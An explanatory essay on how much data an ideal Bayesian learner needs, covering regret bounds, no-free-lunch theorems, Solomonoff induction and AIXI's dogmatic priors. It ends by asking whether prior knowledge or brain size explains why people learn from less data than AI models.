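An ideal learner can still need a lot of data. Haussler and colleagues show that when examples are drawn at random, each new example is expected to give no more information than the one before. They also show that, for every correct prior, the chance of a mistake on the m-th example is at most d/m. Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the set of rules, which is the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

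One kind of rule multiplies each of 1,000 measurements by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes some threshold. The set of such rules has a VC dimension of 1,001, so about 100,000 examples are enough to reduce the chance of a mistake to 1%. For some priors and some distributions of examples, an ideal learner needs at least about half that many.

A learner can learn several things from a single fact and still gain only one bit per label. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) explains this with a learner who has two yes-or-no questions and knows only that their answers differ. Each answer on its own is as uncertain as a coin flip, but learning one reveals the other. Counted separately, the two questions carry two bits of uncertainty, but only two combinations of answers were possible, so there was only one bit to learn. A learner who thought all four combinations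 equally likely would have to ask both questions.

### What the omniscient scientist saves

Log loss gives the most exact comparison between the ideal learner and the omniscient scientist. Over a whole sequence, a forecaster's log losses add up to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the entire sequence. The ideal learner's probability for a sequence is an average over all its hypotheses, weighted by the prior. The true hypothesis contributes one term to that average, and no term is negative, so

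P(data) ≥ P(truth) × P(data | truth)

The last factor is the probability that the omniscient scientist gives to the same data. Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

Learner's loss ≤ scientist's loss + log₂(1 / P(truth))

Haussler and Barron suspect that statisticians had long known this result as a "folk theorem". It limits the learner's total extra loss, however long the sequence. If the truth had a prior probability of one half, the learner loses at most one bit more than the scientist. If the prior probability was one in a million, the learner loses at most 20 bits more. When the data don't come from any of the hypotheses, the same limit applies to the learner's extra loss compared with a scientist who knew from the start which hypothesis would fit the sequence best.

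| Problem | Scientist's average loss over 1,000 observations | Learner's extra loss, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Fair or 60% coin, when it is fair | 1,000 bits | 1 bit |
| 1,024 rules, 10% of labels wrong | 469 bits | 10 bits |
| 1,024 rules, no noise | 0 bits | 10 bits |

For the noisy rules, complete knowledge of the truth would reduce the loss by at most about 2%. Haussler and Barron's results also give a limit on the ideal learner's wrong yes-or-no predictions. Over 10,000 noisy labels, the scientist makes about 1,000 mistakes, and the ideal learner can expect to make at most seven or eight more.

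But the gap can be large compared with the scientist's own loss. Without noise, the scientist makes no mistakes, so all of the learner's loss comes from having to learn. With only 20 noisy labels, the scientist loses about 9 bits on average, and the learner could lose about twice as much. Knowing the truth in advance is most valuable when there are few observations and little noise.

The learner needs 270 flips to identify the coin but loses at most one bit by not knowing it, because the coins behave almost alike. That similarity makes them hard to tell apart, and it also means that mistaking one for another makes little difference when predicting the next flip. A learner who gives heads a 55% chance on the first flip expects to lose only about 0.007 bits more than the scientist.

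How much data a learner needs therefore depends on what it needs the data for. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021) define sample complexity as the number of observations after which the average extra loss per prediction falls to a chosen level. For the two coins, the learner meets a level of 0.01 bits from the first flip but needs about 1,000 flips to reach 0.001 bits.

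Haussler and Barron's comparison assumes that predictions don't affect what happens next. They note that it suits weather forecasting better than learning to fly an aeroplane. A student pilot who loses only a few bits more than an expert could still crash on the first flight, and would then receive no more data.

### Quantities that can take any value

Often the possibilities form a continuous range instead of a list of two or 1,024. If a coin's rate of heads could be any number from 0 to 1, and the prior spreads smoothly over that range, each exact rate has probability zero. The limit log₂(1 / P(truth)) is then infinite, but the learner can still do well, because rates close to the true one predict almost as well.

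Haussler and Barron therefore count all the hypotheses that lose at most r more per observation than the best one. If g(r) is their combined prior probability, the learner's extra loss over n observations is at most

n × r + log(1 / g(r))

A small r makes the first term small but the second term large, because few hypotheses are good enough to count. In many problems with a fixed number of unknown quantities, g(r) shrinks no faster than some power rᵏ. Setting r to k/n is then the best compromise, and the extra loss grows no faster than k log n.

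For the coin, we can calculate the extra loss exactly. Suppose the learner's prior is spread evenly over all possible rates of heads. After h heads in n flips, the learner gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on the next flip, a formula that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. The table compares this learner with a scientist who knows the rate is 60%, on sequences in which exactly 60% of the flips are heads.

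| Flips | Scientist's loss (bits) | Learner's extra loss (bits) | Extra loss as a share of the scientist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 15% |
| 100 | 97 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 971 | 4.7 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 9,710 | 6.3 | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 970,951 | 9.7 | 0.001% |

Ten times as many flips add about 1.7 bits to the learner's extra loss, but they multiply the scientist's own loss by ten. The extra loss from the learner's initial ignorance never stops growing, but it soon becomes negligible per flip.

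A learner's regret is its extra loss compared with someone who knew the best choice from the start. *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (2026) covers a model in which each outcome can depend on the entire past. If at most k of the model's weights are nonzero, the lowest achievable worst-case regret still grows in proportion to k times the logarithm of the number of observations. A Bayesian learner with a suitable prior achieves this rate without knowing in advance how many observations there will be.

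Regret typically grows logarithmically, but not always. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (2026) includes a model in which the number of quantities worth learning grows with the amount of data. In that model, even the best predictor's worst-case regret grows at least as fast as a power of the number of observations. If regret grows as the square root of the number of observations, a hundred times as many observations lead to ten times as much regret. The average regret per observation would still fall, but much more slowly than it does for the coin.

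### Irreducible error

The scientist's own loss is irreducible error. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, prove that the ideal learner's average loss is exactly the sum of two parts:

Average loss = irreducible error + (information gained about the truth) / (number of observations)

They call the second part estimation error. Data can reduce it towards zero in many problems, whereas the irreducible part stays the same however much the learner knows about the process. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives an extreme case. If every label comes from a fresh coin toss, no one can learn to predict the labels. The ideal learner and the omniscient scientist would do equally badly because the labels have no pattern to know.

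Whether an error is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster can observe. *Dimensionless learning based on information* (2025) defines irreducible error as the smallest error that any model can achieve from a given set of inputs. Someone who measured how fast a coin was spinning when it left the hand might predict its landing correctly more than 60% of the time. Some of the loss that was irreducible for a forecaster who knew only the rate of heads would then be avoidable. A better theory or more examples of the same inputs couldn't reduce that loss.

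Jeon, Lee and their co-authors also apply their result to a learner that reads many documents. Its estimation error has two sources, because it has to learn both what all the documents have in common and what is particular to each. More documents reduce the first kind of error. But a learner that knew perfectly what documents have in common would still have to read some of a new one to learn what it is about.

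### Paying for accuracy with errors

The second term in the formula above gives the exact extra loss that learning requires. As Jeon and Van Roy put it, an optimal learner "never makes the same mistake twice", so its total extra loss is, on average, one bit for each bit it learns about the truth. For the two coins, the expected total approaches one bit, which is the information the learner lacked at the start.

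A learner rarely needs the exact truth, however. If a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, stating which tenth of that range contains it takes 3.3 bits, and stating which hundredth takes 6.6. Stating it exactly could take infinitely many. Rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to study the compression of sound and pictures, describes the trade-off between the number of bits kept (the "rate") and the loss from using an approximation in place of the original (the "distortion").

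Jeon and Van Roy apply the theory to learning. Let R(ε) be the smallest number of bits about the truth that would bring the average extra loss per prediction down to ε. They prove that

The smaller of R(ε)/n and ε ≤ average extra loss over n predictions ≤ R(ε)/n + ε

This holds for every ε. The left-hand side means that a learner can't bring its average extra loss below ε until its total extra loss has reached R(ε). A learner that had lost less in total would have acquired fewer than R(ε) bits about the truth, and by definition no summary with so few bits is accurate enough. If each observation answers one yes-or-no question, the learner also needs at least R(ε) observations, since each supplies at most one bit.

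The right-hand side implies that if a short approximation predicts nearly as well as the truth, the ideal learner soon predicts well too, even when the full truth is far too complicated to learn. In an example with text generated by a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, the estimation error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the text. *Supervised Learning as Lossy Compression* (2026) instead fixes the number of bits and uses the inverse of the rate-distortion function to find the smallest possible loss.

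These results average over a correct prior. *The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (2025) shows that a learner that has studied one batch of examples and must predict the next cannot avoid the extra loss by reasoning without a prior. It compares all predictors by their worst-case extra loss over the possible truths. The smallest worst-case extra loss equals the largest amount of information, over all priors, that the new outcomes could still carry about the truth. The predictor that achieves this minimum is Bayesian, with a particular prior.

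*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends the comparison from the omniscient scientist to any rival. Its learner has unlimited computing power and averages over every possible computer program, giving more weight to shorter ones. The programs can use any information the learner already has. A rival's advantage over this learner is at most a fixed constant plus the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the learner lacks.

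For example, a rival might have next year's sports results written into its program. It would predict them perfectly, and no amount of reasoning from this year's results would let the learner match it. But a long program doesn't always give a rival an advantage. If it contained a million random digits unrelated to the results, the rival would do no better than the learner. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that no short program can create the missing information, even with the help of random numbers, so the rival must have received it from somewhere.

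## What prior assumptions save and what they cost

The learner could find one rule out of 1,024 with ten labels because it already knew which rules were possible. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a learner that thinks them all equally likely needs 1,000 bits of information to identify the correct set of answers. Knowing the list of 1,024 rules reduces this to ten bits, so the list can save 990 labels. But the rules of logic and probability don't supply such a list. Could a reasoner that knew only good methods, and assumed nothing about the world, learn quickly?

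### No free lunch

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, argues that any two learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen, on average over all the ways the world could be. Computer scientists call this and similar results the no-free-lunch theorems.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Suppose they are all equally likely and the first two bowls are tasty. Two histories remain, one with a tasty third bowl and one without. They are still equally likely, so the first two bowls don't help predict the third.

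A learning method here is any rule for predicting each bowl from the ones before it, and there are 128 such rules. Two of them, the "repeater" and the "switcher", both predict a tasty bowl on the first morning. After that, the repeater predicts that each bowl will be like the last one, and the switcher predicts the opposite.

| History (T = tasty, N = not) | Repeater's mistakes | Switcher's mistakes |
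|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Both make 12 mistakes in 24 predictions, the same as guessing. All the other rules do too, because the two possible outcomes are equally likely whatever the rule predicts.

Wolpert applies this to cross-validation, a standard technique in which a statistician holds back some of the data and picks the method that predicts them best. "Anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts them worst, does just as well on new cases when results are averaged over all possible labelings.

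Wolpert also rejects an inference that most people would make, that if one of a small set of rules fits a large sample, it will probably fit new cases too. If all labelings are equally likely, such a fit is a coincidence. The chance that any of 1,024 rules fits 100 random labels is less than one in 10²⁷. Someone who saw this happen and still thought all labelings equally likely would have to give either value of the next label a probability of 50%, though most people would give up the assumption instead.

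### Whether equal probabilities are neutral

Giving every labeling the same probability is a very strong assumption, even though it looks like assuming nothing. It implies that no observation is evidence about any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote earlier critics who describe it as the definition of "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

Treating all sequences of coin flips as equally likely is a strong assumption. For 1,000 flips, it makes the reasoner more than 99% sure that between 45% and 55% will be heads, which is close to being certain that the coin is fair. Laplace's learner from the last section instead spread its prior evenly over the possible rates of heads. After ten heads in a row, it gives the next head a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, while someone who spreads probability evenly over sequences still gives it 50%. Both priors are uniform, so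 a rule to "treat all possibilities alike" is not enough to choose between them.

Wolpert answers that the burden of proof is on the user of a method to show that the true distribution of problems favours it, because as many distributions favour one method as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this assumes a uniform distribution over those distributions, which Wolpert must also justify. They accept a weaker conclusion that doesn't need this assumption, namely that every method that draws conclusions from data alone does badly in some situation where another does well.

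They then point out that most methods need more than data to reach conclusions. Bayes' rule also needs a prior, and many other techniques need a set of candidate rules. One can prove that such a method does well relative to the assumptions it receives. This kind of justification exists for cross-validation but not for anti-cross-validation. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) adds that no set of assumptions has an absolute justification, one showing that it would work well in every situation.

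Good methods are better than bad ones, but they require an input that they can't produce. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made a related argument about all learning from experience. We expect the future to resemble the past, but our only evidence that it will is that it has done so before, which is circular. Some philosophers reply that each inference relies on a local assumption, such as that the coins in this bag are of two kinds, rather than on one general assumption of uniformity. They say people can test a local assumption using further assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this closer to how science works, but they admit that it replaces Hume's circle with a regress.

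### Real problems are simpler than random ones

A different reply is that the problems people face are nothing like a random draw from all possible problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) support this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by measuring how far data can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but at most one string in about 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the string itself.

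Real data are in this tiny minority. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image collections and data tables, and most sets of labels shrank far more than random labels could. They also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into pictures and gave them to networks designed for image recognition. The networks still learned to predict new cases, though the pictures had no meaningful spatial structure. A general preference for simple patterns seems useful in very different fields.

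People mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern, which creates a selection effect. Researchers also learned that real data is simple by looking at it. That simplicity is a good reason to ignore Wolpert's average in practice, but a reasoner that knew only methods would not know about it.

### A prior for every computable pattern

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious prior so far, which favours simplicity and covers every pattern that a computer could produce. Imagine feeding a computer a program chosen by coin flips. Any particular program of 10 bits comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and any particular program of 30 bits with probability one in a billion. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, defines the prior probability of some data as the chance that the computer's output begins with them:

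M(data) = the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with the data

To predict the next digit, the learner compares the total weight of the programs that go on to print a 1 with the total weight of those that go on to print a 0. This is Bayes' rule again, with programs as hypotheses. If the first thousand digits alternate between 0 and 1, a short program that alternates forever has far more weight than one that contains all thousand digits and then does something else.

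Suppose the data come from a source that is itself computable, possibly with random outcomes, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. The prior then gives the true source a weight of roughly 2⁻ᴷ. By the limit in the last section, the learner loses at most about K bits more than an omniscient scientist. For yes-or-no outcomes, the squared difference between the learner's probability and the true one is at most half the expected extra log loss, measured with natural logarithms. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693, in those units, so

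Total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K ≈ 0.35 × K

This holds for a sequence of any length, apart from a constant that depends on the computer. For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the total, so the learner can expect to make at most about 35,000 predictions that are off by at least that much. In a sequence of a billion digits, that is about 0.0035% of the predictions.

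The guarantee is much weaker for short sequences. If the source is deterministic, someone who always predicts 50% has a squared error of 0.25 each time and takes 1,386 observations to reach the bound of 347. Until then, the bound doesn't ensure that Solomonoff's learner does better than someone who always predicts 50%.

The bound also covers the entire sequence, including parts that nobody needs to predict. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of distinguishing black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but if the sequence contains the films as well as the labels, K includes the complexity of whatever produces the films. Bauwens and Kuznetsov therefore look at errors on the labels alone. The total of the squared errors stays finite, and its limit depends on the length of the classifying program,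 not on the films. The total of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly. For some sequences of inputs, this happens even if the right label is always 0.

### Two problems with the universal prior

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior. Doing so would require finding every program that eventually prints the data and adding up their weights, but no method can determine whether each program still running will do so. As more programs are run for longer, the total weight found can only rise. But a prediction compares two such totals, so it can move in either direction, and there is no general way to tell how close it is to its final value.

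The other problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Using Solomonoff's prior therefore requires choosing a reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists treat this choice as largely insignificant because the priors from any two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor. Programs for one machine can run on the other with a translator, which adds the same length to every program.

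But the constant can be large. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, a source whose complexity is 1,000 bits on one machine could have a complexity of 11,000 bits on the other. The limit on squared error then rises from 347 to about 3,800, and the bound guarantees nothing better than always predicting 50% would achieve until about 15,000 observations. This makes the guarantee worthless to someone with a few hundred observations, though it makes no difference to someone with a billion. Young (2026) notes in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make the limit arbitrarily large. An engineer could design a universal machine on which a one-bit program prints next year's sports results, or a false version of them.

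*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that the universal prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. That seems fair for weighting programs by length, but the principles don't determine which universal machine runs the programs. As Leike and Hutter (2015) describe in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by looking for a stable distribution over machines, based on how easily each can simulate the others, but he proved that no such distribution exists.

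Young's learner tries to learn from experience which machine suits its world. It starts with a prior over machines, updates it on a collection of earlier sequences, and uses the result to predict new ones. Its average extra loss per sequence falls to zero as the collection grows. But Young also proves that every such prior over machines is equivalent to an ordinary Solomonoff prior on some machine, so the learner still has to start with a prior it didn't learn from experience.

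### The penalty for a wrong prior

Haussler and colleagues work out what it costs to start in the wrong place. Suppose chance selects the true hypothesis with probabilities Q, but the learner believes the probabilities are P. Compared with a learner that had the right prior, the limit on its expected extra loss rises by

Penalty = the sum over hypotheses of Q × log₂(Q/P)

Suppose that half the coins in the bag are biased. If the learner thinks 55% are, its error adds only about 0.007 bits to the one bit it had to learn anyway. If it thinks only 1% are, the error adds 2.3 bits. Small errors in a prior therefore matter little unless they give the truth a very low probability.

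If one hypothesis is certainly true, the penalty reduces to the limit from the last section, about 20 bits for a prior probability of one in a million. When a learner is almost certain that a biased coin is fair, we can convert the penalty into a number of flips, because each flip of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time provides an average of 0.029 bits of evidence that it isn't fair.

| Prior probability of the truth | Log loss at most | Flips to reach even odds, 60% coin | Flips to reach even odds, 90% coin |
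|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits | 228 | 12 |
| 1 in a million | 20 bits | 686 | 38 |
| 1 in a trillion | 40 bits | 1,372 | 75 |
| 0 | no limit | never | never |

After the given number of flips, the evidence for the truth balances the prior on average. A learner with the one-in-a-million prior needs almost 700 flips to reach the point where an open-minded learner starts. But the number of flips grows slowly as the prior becomes more extreme, so a one-in-a-trillion prior takes only twice as many to overcome. Haussler and colleagues also show that if the set of rules has a small VC dimension, the chance of a mistake eventually becomes small under almost any prior, provided that the prior doesn't rule out any pattern of labels the rules allow. A later section covers possibilities to which a prior gives a probability of exactly zero.

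### When a bad prior lasts forever

These results apply to learners that only observe a sequence. An agent whose actions determine what it sees may never receive the evidence that would correct its prior. Leike and Hutter prove this for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which has a universal prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

The main example is called a dogmatic prior. It can be built around any habit of behaviour that a computer could follow. It gives a weight of 10/11 to a world that is ordinary as long as the agent keeps the habit, but in which the agent gets no further reward after breaking it once. The other 1/11 goes to the usual universal prior. Every computable environment still has some probability, so the mixture is also a universal prior.

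While the agent keeps the habit, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so their weights stay at 10/11 and 1/11 whatever it observes. If rewards range from 0 to 1, breaking the habit can be worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, even if it would lead to perfect rewards in the ordinary world. The agent will therefore keep the habit as long as it expects a reward of more than 1/11 from doing so.

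Suppose the task is to predict binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the habit gets every third digit right. The agent earns 1/3 on average and sees no reason to change, while someone tossing a coin would earn 1/2. The agent isn't making a mistake by the definition at the start, because its choice is the best one given its prior and its observations. It learns to predict its own rewards correctly, but never learns what would have happened if it had acted differently.

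This can happen even if the prior isn't extreme. The dogmatic prior still gives the usual universal prior a weight of 1/11, so a learner that only predicted would lose at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, by using it. With the same prior, the agent can miss most of the available reward for as long as it exists. *From AGI to ASI* is right that no other agent earns more than AIXI on average under AIXI's own prior, but Leike and Hutter show that almost any behaviour, including doing nothing, is close to optimal under some universal prior.

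The threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward, and Bayesian agents with long enough horizons do learn to act well in a class of environments where they can always recover from a bad move. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the dogmatic prior to further classes of environments.

Most later replies make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) accepts that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally and suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, design an agent that takes a random action a small fraction of the time. They prove that, with suitable settings, its behaviour eventually comes arbitrarily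 close to optimal if its hypothesis space contains the truth about its future rewards. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can do this in every computable environment.

But "the best possible behaviour" here means the best from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has explored its way into a trap it can't escape still meets this standard, because no action open to it would be better. Leike and Hutter had already warned that an earlier exploring agent must take actions that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent leaves exploration to mentors, and the share of time they spend on it falls towards zero. This only helps if there are mentors who already know how to explore safely, and one of the paper's main guarantees still depends on how much weight the prior gives to the true environment.

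### What a correct prior would be

Someone could find the correct prior for the bag of coins by examining other coins from the same bag. The prior would then save flips on the next coin because the others had already been flipped. Examining about 400 coins would usually give the proportion of biased ones to within five percentage points, and as the penalty formula shows, an error of that size is harmless if the two kinds are about equally common. But identifying each coin takes 270 flips, so examining 400 would take more than 100,000.

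Our universe was not drawn from a population of universes. Wolpert suggests that physics might in principle determine how often each kind of learning problem arises, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald see little reason to believe that such a distribution exists. If they are right, a "correct prior" for the laws of nature can't mean a prior that matches the true frequencies.

A "correct" prior could mean any coherent prior that honestly represents the reasoner's beliefs, as subjective Bayesians hold, but such a prior needn't contain any knowledge of the world. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, most statisticians are more pragmatic and assume that the truth is somewhere in their hypothesis space, then choose a prior because it is easy to calculate with or limits the damage in the worst case. Such a prior is correct only in the sense that it works well enough if the hypothesis space does contain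 the truth.

How fast a reasoner learns depends on whether its prior gives the truth a high probability. A lucky guess could do that, but it wouldn't be knowledge. Without luck, the prior has to come from earlier evidence, and *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the regress that follows. What we believe today depends on what we believed yesterday and what we have learned since, and yesterday's beliefs depended on those of the day before. The chain has to start with a belief that none of the reasoner's own evidence has shaped.

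## Whether prior knowledge explains why people learn from less data than AI models

A newborn has no evidence of its own, but its brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If this gives people a good prior, it could explain why they often learn from far fewer examples than AI models do.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by age 18 at 15 waking hours a day. Developers train the most advanced AI models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as much. Patel makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, and even if the 16 years of life before the first lesson are counted as data, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times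 as much for their self-driving cars.

People who think prior knowledge explains most of the gap reply that many such comparisons are unfair. A teenager already knows about roads, moving objects and other people's intentions, while a neural network usually starts from random numbers. This reply works for the 20 hours of driving practice, but not for the 200 million words, which already include everything a child hears. Prior knowledge could explain that figure only if it came from evolution or from experience other than words.

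### Taking knowledge away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They designed a game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They then made versions that changed how the game looked or, in one case, how its ladders worked, but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

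| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
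| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are masked | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks did. This fits the earlier point that a prior that favours the wrong hypotheses can be worse than an uninformative one.

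The 20-minute average probably understates how hard the last version was, because many people gave up before finishing and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The players also still knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. But a cluttered screen is harder to remember, so lost knowledge may not explain the whole delay.

The full game was too difficult for the learning programs of the time, but Dubey and colleagues compared people's performance with a program's on a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish it, or 6,500 when new textures removed the familiar cues. A program that learned by trial and error, with a built-in reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million with or without the cues. Removing the cues therefore reduced people's advantage from about 1,300 times to about 600. The remaining advantage must come from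 knowledge that the new textures left intact, from a better way of learning, or from both.

### Giving knowledge to a program

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, tried the opposite approach. Their program, EMPA, starts with the assumptions that the world contains objects, that some of them move towards goals, and that contact between them can push, destroy or pick something up. It uses Bayes' rule to infer each game's rules, then plans how to win.

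EMPA and 300 people played 90 simple video games. EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of them. Double DQN, a well-known program that starts without EMPA's prior knowledge, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player must find a key and reach an exit while avoiding fast-moving monsters. People and EMPA could finish all the levels within 500 steps, but Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and hadn't won the fifth after a million.

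With only ten types of object, EMPA's hypothesis space still contains more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. But identifying one of that many equally likely games takes only about 125 bits of information, so a few hundred well-chosen actions can be enough. The choice of actions matters, since EMPA failed at many games when the researchers made it explore at random.

Its prior was also unusually well suited to the test. The games are written in a description language, and EMPA's hypotheses are written in part of the same language. EMPA also received a list of the objects and their positions, whereas people had to find them on a screen. The experiment shows that a model with suitable prior knowledge can learn as fast as people, but not that people learn fast for the same reason.

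Better learning methods can also close part of the gap without human knowledge. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program, learns to predict how a game will respond and uses these predictions to plan. With about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It did very badly on some of the others, where rewards are rare and knowing what to explore helps.

### What evolution could have passed on

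Patel argues that evolution can't have done for people what training on trillions of tokens does for an AI model, because the human genome is too small to store the result. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a frontier model (the numbers that training adjusts) take up terabytes. The genome actually holds at most about 750 megabytes, since each of its roughly 3 billion letters is one of four and carries at most two bits.

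A child therefore can't inherit anything like a finished language model, but it could inherit a good prior. A prior can be much shorter than the knowledge it helps someone acquire, as EMPA's few basic ideas are much shorter than a list of all the games it could learn. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings and goals for learning, and that the brain does the equivalent of training during a person's life. Those settings would affect which conclusions a child draws from experience, so they would partly act as a prior.

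A result by Ebtekar and colleagues on rival predictors gives a rough limit on how much the genome's information could help a learner. Apart from a constant, an ideal learner without that information would have a total loss at most about 6 billion bits higher than one with it. Over a frontier model's 10 trillion tokens, that is 0.0006 bits per token. Over a child's 200 million words, it is 30 bits per word, the same loss as guessing each word at random from a list of a billion. So inherited knowledge could make a large difference to a learner with a child's amount of data, but hardly any to an ideal learner with a frontier model's.

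Children also learn from their senses, and estimates of how much they take in vary widely. Patel thinks that counting all the senses would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still well below a frontier model's. But if one eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second, a child receives about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits through it by age 12. That is more than ten times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text, at about four bits per token. Much of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier, so neither estimate is a good measure of how much a child could learn from what they see.

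Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, points out that vision probably makes up more than 99% of this sensory data. Yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need a missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. The quantity of sensory data therefore can't be why people learn quickly. A deafblind child can still act on things and feel what happens, which a model that only reads text can't do.

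### Would a larger model need less data?

People might learn from less data than AI models simply because their brains are larger. Larger models need less data to reach the same log loss. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, while Patel estimates that a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion parameters.

Patel answers with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data,

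Loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible error of predicting text. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The paper's exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. Suppose a developer has divided it between parameters and data in the best way. Then adding 1% to N and taking 1% from D must leave the loss unchanged, which requires

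α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The parameter term is therefore β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term. With unlimited parameters it would disappear, and the data term could grow to 1.82 times its size before the loss returned to its old level. Since that term is proportional to 1/D^0.28, the amount of data could fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to about 10. The same equation gives the saving from a limited increase in size.

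| Parameters multiplied by | Data needed for the same loss divided by |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 |
| Unlimited | 8.5 |

If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times as large as the model, which would reduce its need for data by a factor of only 4.5. Other constants in the formula give similar answers. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to a different collection of text and finds that both exponents are about 0.353, which limits the reduction to a factor of 7. If the exponents were equal, they would have to be about 0.1 to give a reduction by a factor of 1,000.

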